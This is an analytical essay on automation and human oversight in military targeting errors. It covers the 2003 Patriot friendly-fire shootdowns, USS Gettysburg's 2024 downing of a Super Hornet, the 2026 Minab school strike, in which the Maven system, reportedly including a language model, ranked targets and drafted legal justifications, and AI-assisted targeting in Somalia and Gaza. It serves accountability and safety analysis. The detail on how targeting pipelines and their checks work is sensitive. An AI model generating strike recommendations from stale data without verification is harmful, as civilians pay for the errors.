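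On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would have been heading for the battery. The aircraft gave no valid reply to the battery's identification query. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and according to the British inquiry, quoted by Ding, they had "about one minute" to decide. The inquiry also found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a neighbouring unit's link and had an incomplete picture of the aircraft around them. They fired, killing both airmen. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

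Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted to check again before each shot. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week later, interference between Patriot radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher that became ready fired at once. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the Patriot killed the pilot.

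The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it meant that when the computer was in automatic mode, a routine order to bring the launchers to "ready" was in effect an order to fire. Hawley believes that the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the board already knew that the track was false, while the officer had only moments to work it out.

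### What Hawley found and what the army changed

In 2004 the head of the army's air-defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's team read documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sets out the two main findings. The Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, a job that people do badly. The crews had also relied on the automation too much, as the laboratory research on complacency would predict. Hawley's team did not put most of the blame on the crews, because they had done what the army trained them to do.

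The army's own board criticised the Patriot community's "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that consisted of memorised drills instead of practice in judging unclear situations. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules require. A law that calls for human control then achieves little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

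Hawley had predicted trouble in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. He had an interest in being proved right, but a senior warrant officer on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in 2005. It found that the Patriot's system for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it and recommended giving operators more control.

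The US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, made the quickest change. After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so the rule largely ended the Patriot's role in the war. It prevented further friendly fire, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. If Iraq had, one could have got through and killed troops, as at Dhahran in 1991.

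The army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and replaces the improvised use of standby. It also added more oversight of firing decisions, and instructors now use cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But the army did not make training substantially longer, and it largely ignored the reform that Hawley's team considered most important, a programme of deliberate practice under expert instructors. Units bought extra training equipment instead. The army also kept moving operators to other posts before they became expert. A few years later the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the army's training standard provided.

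### Crew error or software development

Ding argues that these accidents originate much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the product. The people who will use it try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive, so confusing displays and known faults are still there when the software is used in combat. Ding presents this as an addition to normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, which both mainly examine how an organisation runs a system it already has.

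The best evidence for this view comes from the Vincennes. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast a contact was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to subtract one reading from another in the middle of a battle. The navy helped with the written requirements only in a single meeting of a few hours. US auditors also criticised the tests of Aegis because crews could work out roughly when and from where the practice threats would come. The auditors had finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape what they were told, though their report came out three weeks after it.

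Ding also points out that the official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Military officers usually staff investigation boards, and Ding thinks they avoid implicating senior procurement officials. A board that examines only what happened in the control room won't find causes elsewhere.

One weakness of the argument is that waterfall was the Pentagon's usual method, so it presumably also produced systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. Three accidents and a 2017 navy collision can show how the process contributed, but not how much it raised the risk. Ding contrasts these cases with air force software that helped schedule the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Engineers repaired the software within 12 hours with its users' help. But this was a single 17-day operation, as Ding acknowledges, and planning flights is a different task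 from choosing what to shoot at.

Dhahran fits the theory less well than Ding suggests. The army did misjudge how long crews would run their batteries, as one would expect if developers and users rarely talked. But programmers changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, partly in response to reports from the field. According to Skeel, one of these changes created a fault by leaving the clock conversion inconsistent.

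Poor design does not fully excuse the crews either. Rogers's adviser on the Vincennes only had to glance at the console in front of him. Crist also noted that Rogers had put an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating the air picture, which removed a check on the reports. Design and crew error can both contribute, since a bad display makes mistakes more likely and a good crew catches some of them. Hawley's experience suggests that fixing only one does not work. When the army improved the Patriot's controls, operators needed more training to use them.

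### USS Gettysburg, 2024

A US warship made a similar mistake 36 years after the Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe its findings.

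The Truman's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The Gettysburg's crew missed some messages and concluded that all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets as "unknown", then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

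The pilot and weapons officer of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The missile aimed at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it after the missile's motor had burned out. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to see that something was wrong, after noticing that what the crew had called a missile was now marked as friendly.

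The Gettysburg's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that it wasn't working that night. As in the identification experiments with soldiers' transponders, a missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy. In an invented example, 20 friendly aircraft approach for every hostile missile. If working equipment misses 2% of friendly replies, a contact that doesn't reply is hostile about 71% of the time. If faulty equipment misses half of them, ten friendly aircraft appear silent for each missile, and only 9% of silent contacts are hostile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault could therefore reasonably conclude that a silent contact is hostile, and usually be wrong.

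Other checks were missing too. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the day's attack.

The investigators held the captain, whom the navy had already relieved of command, responsible. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. In its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the navy blames too little joint training, poor backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Yet a navy officer told reporters that the identification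 fault was in software across the fleet, and another said the navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis. This supports Ding's complaint about where inquiries place the blame, although the navy did trace and repair the software.

The Vincennes crew misreported accurate sensor data, while the Gettysburg crew trusted equipment that was failing. Telling crews to trust the system more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm on the Gettysburg. Supervisors need some way to tell whether the equipment is working, such as a prominent warning when the identification system is down.

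### Near misses and uncounted successes

Two more friendly-fire incidents followed in 2026, but investigators have not published full findings on either. On 2 March, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. On 4 December, the pilot of an F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported that the command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) noted that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. It is not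 yet known whether a machine or a person misclassified the target in either incident.

A full inquiry can establish the order of events to the second if the equipment recorded them, and it can find a fault that affects a whole fleet. It is harder to establish what would have happened otherwise, as the disagreement between Crist and Crowe shows. Some information may also be unavailable to investigators or the public. Fogarty never obtained the airliner's flight recorder, and the navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg before publication.

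Inquiries are least useful for estimating how often crews fail. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made 11 engagements in 2003, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents (25%), including the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. Even if the 11 engagements were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The 18% also leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews correctly left alone. If they had tracked a hypothetical 10,000 friendly flights, they would have shot down 1 in 5,000, which would be a measure of the danger to a pilot rather than of how far to trust a decision to fire.

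Near misses could fill part of this gap, but forces seldom investigate them as thoroughly as shootdowns. Hawley heard several reports of Patriots almost firing on friendly aircraft in 1991, and the army did not act on them. The Gettysburg report covers the second and third Super Hornets only because the ship had hit the first.

Successful vetoes are even rarer in the published record, because when an operator recognises a false track and holds fire, there is no accident to investigate. Accident reports include some of the errors that crews missed but almost none of those they caught, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of a machine's errors supervisors miss. To measure that share, a force would have to log every wrong classification that its crews rejected as well as those on which they fired.

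## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US forces attacked an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and US forces attacked it because their target database still listed it as a military site. They had had about ten years to notice this mistake, far longer than the minutes or seconds available to the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nearly all public knowledge of the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

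### The attack and the official response

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9:45 that morning, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International. The provincial governor said that missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school an hour later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. A father whose two sons died told The Washington Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the first explosion threw him through the air (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

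Published death tolls run from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media first gave a total of at least 175, and later 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Some other reports give 168 as the total and may have mistaken the number of children for the number of dead. Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures because the Iranian authorities shut down the internet when the war began.

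The US government has not accepted blame, but there is strong evidence that its forces carried out the strike. At a press conference on 4 March, the military showed a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* noted. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

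President Trump at first blamed Iran. He later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). An officer from outside CENTCOM had already submitted the findings of a formal investigation in April. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, and they were still unpublished on 26 November. In September, the UN mission published its finding that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*).

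### The building and its file

Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. They also show that a sports field appeared on the asphalt and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the dividing wall to 2015 and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

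The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the US target database. Every potential target has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry up to date. A person who knows the process said the agency responsible for this building was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. If neither was sure which of them was responsible, each could have assumed the other was checking.

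The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported these details. The DIA had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy, so an old entry for a minor naval building was especially likely to stay uncorrected.

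Accounts differ on what the entry contained. The preliminary inquiry found that the DIA's coding labelled the school a military target. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. None of these accounts indicates that the entry mentioned a school.

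It is also unclear how the building came to be on the target list for this war. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this one had not already been among them. An online essay, *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, supposes that the whole naval compound was listed as a single target before 2013, with an aiming point on what later became the school, and that this target then remained in a contingency plan. That is conjecture, but it would explain how a school became a target without anyone choosing to attack one. However, planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. If the school was one of those, someone had recently picked it from the old data, which would be harder to excuse.

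### The note from 2019

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. At least one other intelligence database is also not linked to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

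Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July to ask why the analyst's concerns "were ignored" and what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target (Kaine, 2026). The second question may be more useful. If the newspaper's account is right, the people who revalidated the target could not see the analyst's note, so telling them to take warnings more seriously would not have helped.

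Reviewers reportedly used images taken seven years before the strike, in 2019. The fence and the new entrances had appeared about three years earlier. If the reported age is right, the images probably showed a building that was no longer part of the base, so their age would not be enough to explain the error. The analyst may have spotted the changes in similar images.

Old images therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that changes show up only when someone compares pictures from different years, so a reviewer who sees only one set of images has little reason to doubt the label. The low-prevalence effect would also make reviewers more likely to overlook a wrong entry when they confirm long lists of mostly correct ones.

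### The warnings and the approval

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

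Unlike most other checks, these warnings depended on the age of the intelligence, not its content, so they could work even though nobody in the approval chain knew about the school. But they apparently covered many targets and did not single out Minab. A commander who faced hundreds of them could not have told which ones mattered without checking them all.

That would have been a lot of work, but probably feasible. If re-verifying a target took an hour (an assumed figure), 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war. They also chose when to attack. The chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, who died in the first day's strikes, may have determined the date, but that would not explain why a minor building at a naval base had to be on the first day's list.

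Before a US strike, staff nominate the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Nobody has said publicly who approved this strike. A separate, optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted this target.

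Albergotti describes another chance to catch an error in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when people normally review the targets again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is not known whether anyone did so before the Minab strike.

Several of these checks could not have found the error, because they relied on the same record.

| Check | What it relied on | Could it have revealed the school? |
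|---|---|---|
| Repeated reviews of the target | The database entry and, reportedly, images from about 2019 | Only if a reviewer had compared the images with older ones |
| Software's target recommendation | The database entry | No |
| Legal review | The same military classification | No |
| Estimate of civilian deaths | The building's supposed military use | No |
| No-strike list | A separate list of protected sites, reportedly out of date | Only if the school was on it |
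| Warnings about old intelligence | The age of the intelligence | Yes, if someone had then looked again |
| The 2019 note | An analyst's own observation | Yes, if reviewers could have seen it |
| New images or an internet search | The building's current use | Yes |

Just Security argues that legal review would not have exposed the mistake if the lawyers started from the DIA's classification. The same applies to the estimate of civilian deaths, since an officer who believes a building is an unoccupied military facility will expect few.

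The checks that used separate sources of information were in poor condition. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Hegseth cut the office's staff. Two Israeli officials said that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. A cross-check might not have been independent anyway, because many locations on the joint target lists came from Israeli intelligence. It is not known whether this one did.

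### Why accurate missiles did not help

Satellite images show precision hits on the school and at least six IRGC buildings, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive. Two buildings on the base had impact marks in the centre of their roofs. Bryant, who reviewed the images, called the strikes "picture perfect".

The missiles apparently landed very close to their aiming points. The mistake was about what stood at those points, so greater accuracy only made the missiles more likely to hit the school.

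Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, suggested to Air Force Times that the main problem was how close the base was to the school. They were less than 100 yards apart. That could explain a missile that was aimed at the base and missed, but the preliminary finding was that the school building was itself listed as a target. If the target file had been correct, missiles this accurate would probably have let US forces destroy the buildings on the base and leave the school standing, although the blasts could still have hurt children.

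The accounts conflict on the timing of the explosions, which partly determines whether anyone had a chance to divert the later missiles after the first one hit. According to Just Security, three missiles struck, though the UN mission counted two. In Just Security's account, the principal had time after the first explosion to move pupils to a prayer room and call their parents before the second missile hit that room. The father at the front door remembered two more blasts within about ten seconds of the first, which would have left nobody time to react. He also said that he arrived at 11:20, more than half an hour after the time the governor gave for the strike. A local media organization with government ties was present at his interview.

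### What Maven did in the campaign

During the campaign, the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the American unit best placed to attack a target and proposed a route and a weapon. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference.

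Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Users can ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations, for example, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Two people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them while the United States was planning the Iran campaign.

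Reports differ on how much of this Claude did. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti says it scans and summarizes documents. Cooper said people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

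According to Air Force Times, Maven also drafted a legal justification for each strike. If it used the old entry to draft the one for the school, the lawyers would have received a well-organized argument for a mistaken strike. No published account establishes that this happened.

By the White House's count, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days. Staff therefore had to prepare about three times as many targets for the first day as for an average day, although they had more time to do it.

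Maven's 60% accuracy at identifying objects, which some coverage of the strike cites, has little bearing on Minab. The school was a fixed building on a list, and nobody needed software to find it or to recognize it as a building. Even a perfect image classifier would have passed it on as a military site if its only task was to match the building to the coordinates in the file.

### Human error or overreliance on software

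Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or not added it to the database. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

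The dates support this view. The school had separated from the base by 2016, and Project Maven, from which the current system developed, began only in 2017. A similar error occurred without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens.

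Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people can and a simple internet search would have found the school. Software with the right task and data could have caught the error, but AI was already part of the targeting process and the school remained on the list. Maven cannot itself correct the official database. Since the strike, CENTCOM and Palantir have changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, which suggests that it did not do this well enough in February.

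Bloomberg later published a less favourable account, summarized by EconoTimes, citing people involved in the internal review. In that account, the records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

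David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on a recommendation.

The two accounts mostly concern different stages. People created the false label and failed to correct it for a decade, and the software may then have made others less likely to question it. Just Security suggested in its early analysis that AI may have "laundered" the old error by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. An officer who opens a file from 2013 can see that it is old, but might assume someone had just checked the same entry if it appeared in a new, ranked list with coordinates and a proposed weapon.

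According to CNN's report, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. They therefore knew that some of it might be wrong, but accepted the risk to save time. That is a different failure from trusting a machine too much. Staff below them may never have seen the warnings and may have trusted the list. Training against automation bias might have helped those staff, but it would not have changed the commanders' decision.

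It is also uncertain whether the staff cuts contributed to the strike. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). A specialist who looked at the area around the base would have had a good chance of noticing a playground. But there were more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so even the full team might not have checked this one.

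The Pentagon could test the claim of overreliance with its own logs. Among targets whose entries were equally old, it could compare how often staff re-verified those that Maven recommended and those that reached the list in other ways. If staff checked both groups equally rarely, haste and the database would explain most of the failure. If they checked Maven's recommendations less often, that would be evidence that the software made them less careful. The logs could also show whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on the screens of the people who approved the strikes.

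Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. Both accounts of the Minab strike fit this description.

### What one case can support

Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. Anyone with satellite images can check that a fence separated the school from the base, and several news organizations have done so. The outdated database entry is also well supported, since The New York Times, The Washington Post, CNN and Bloomberg all reported it. But their reporters may well have spoken to some of the same officials, so the reports may not be independent.

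The claim that warnings were bypassed rests on three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The claim of overconfidence in Maven rests on the judgment of people in the internal review, and no published measurement supports it. Many of those involved also have an interest in where the blame falls, which readers cannot allow for when they do not know who is speaking. The DIA looks better if commanders bypassed warnings, CENTCOM looks better if the DIA supplied bad data, and people who built or promoted Maven benefit if the cause was human error.

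Even well-placed sources may know only part of the story. According to Cohen, CENTCOM has given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews. A US official defended the delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That account is consistent with most of the explanations above, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another.

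The case shows that a wrong entry can pass repeated reviews and human approval when the reviewers depend on the same file, but not how often this happens. The error rate can't be calculated from one known school among 13,000 targets, because nobody has published a check of the others. If CNN's sources are right, commanders approved other targets with old intelligence too. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 of the first day's targets had ten-year-old entries and that 1% of those buildings had changed use. Five entries would have been wrong. If the school was one of them, the other four could easily have been empty offices or warehouses, whose destruction would have attracted far less attention than the deaths of more than 100 children.

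## What is known of AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Ukraine

Minab was a single strike, so it cannot show whether target-recommendation software makes wrong strikes more or less common. Longer campaigns could in principle, and there is public evidence about the US air campaign in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza and the drone war in Ukraine.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what happened to civilians before and after that date, using records from Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the counts, and the rates per 100 strikes are calculated from them.

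| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven was meant partly to find more targets and find them faster, so its developers would have hoped for a rise in strikes, but commanders may have had other reasons to attack more often.

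The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about 9 strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the risk to civilians had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in four. The death rate is even less stable, since ten deaths in one house would raise the later rate by six or seven deaths per 100 strikes.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which ended a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more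 on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll even if software had no effect.

Comparing two-year periods cannot separate these causes, because the looser rules already applied for about the last nine months of the "before" period. Splitting the strikes into three periods would be more informative. If harm per strike rose in the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second rise in 2018 would point more towards Maven, though the numbers may be too small to show either pattern.

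The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 that either had at least two credible sources or were confirmed by US forces. All local allegations total 244 to 407, while US forces had acknowledged five deaths. The minimums in the Maven comparison total 104 for four years alone, so the comparison probably includes weaker claims or cases that Airwars added later. It can also be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. A UN analysis reported by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and classed only 14 as "US supported", whereas Airwars attributes 64 to US forces in roughly the same period.

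Official casualty counts can miss civilian deaths. In April 2018 US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Nobody has said whether Maven played any part in that strike.

Even a finding of no errors in Somalia would be weak evidence about the present Maven Smart System. The 2017 software was an early set of image models, and Palantir replaced Google as the main technology partner after Google left in 2018. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models probably suffered less from distribution shift there than elsewhere. But supervision may have been weaker there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than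 the better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading of the numbers, but they don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But strikes rose from 64 to 153, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% for total civilian deaths to stay the same.

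### The car at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows more clearly how better detection can lead to harm. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound, and the people monitoring the surveillance missed the car. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

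The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results, so the incident is not officially considered a mistake.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected a vehicle on the road, as its developers had trained it to do. An accuracy test would count that as a success, and a better model would have found the car too. But the commander needed to know who was in the car and why they were there, and detecting a vehicle does not establish either. If nobody had noticed the car, it might have driven past.

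The case for using Maven in the Baghdadi raid is also strong. A car approaching at night could have carried armed men coming to help him, and a team that overlooked it could have lost soldiers. But each extra object that software detects gives a supervisor another decision to make, in this case during a raid. A force that gets better at detecting vehicles, but no better at telling labourers from fighters, will attack more labourers as well as more fighters.

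### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to recommend targets. One program, the Gospel, reportedly proposes buildings, while another, Lavender, marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes two human checks. An analyst decides whether the proposal qualifies as a target, and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

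Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and at one point had marked 37,000 of them. It relied on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time.

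The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently before an attack. The two accounts differ partly because the military described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

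The 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check early in the war, before the army approved wide use of Lavender's list. Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people on the list and judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The figure is therefore the share of people on the list who did not belong there. It cannot be the share of all civilians whom Lavender marked by mistake, because 10% of Gaza's more than two million inhabitants would have made the list several times longer than it was.

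A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. If staff sampled 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 7% and 14%, or between about 2,600 and 5,200 people. These are estimates of wrong entries, not wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and may have removed some names after review.

Several things could make the real error rate higher than 10%:

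- The staff who checked the sample may have relied on the same phone records and informants as the software. If a militant had given his phone to a cousin, both could have mistaken the cousin for the militant.
- A person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. Some of the officers said the system also marked police and civil defence workers, whose behaviour resembled that of militants.
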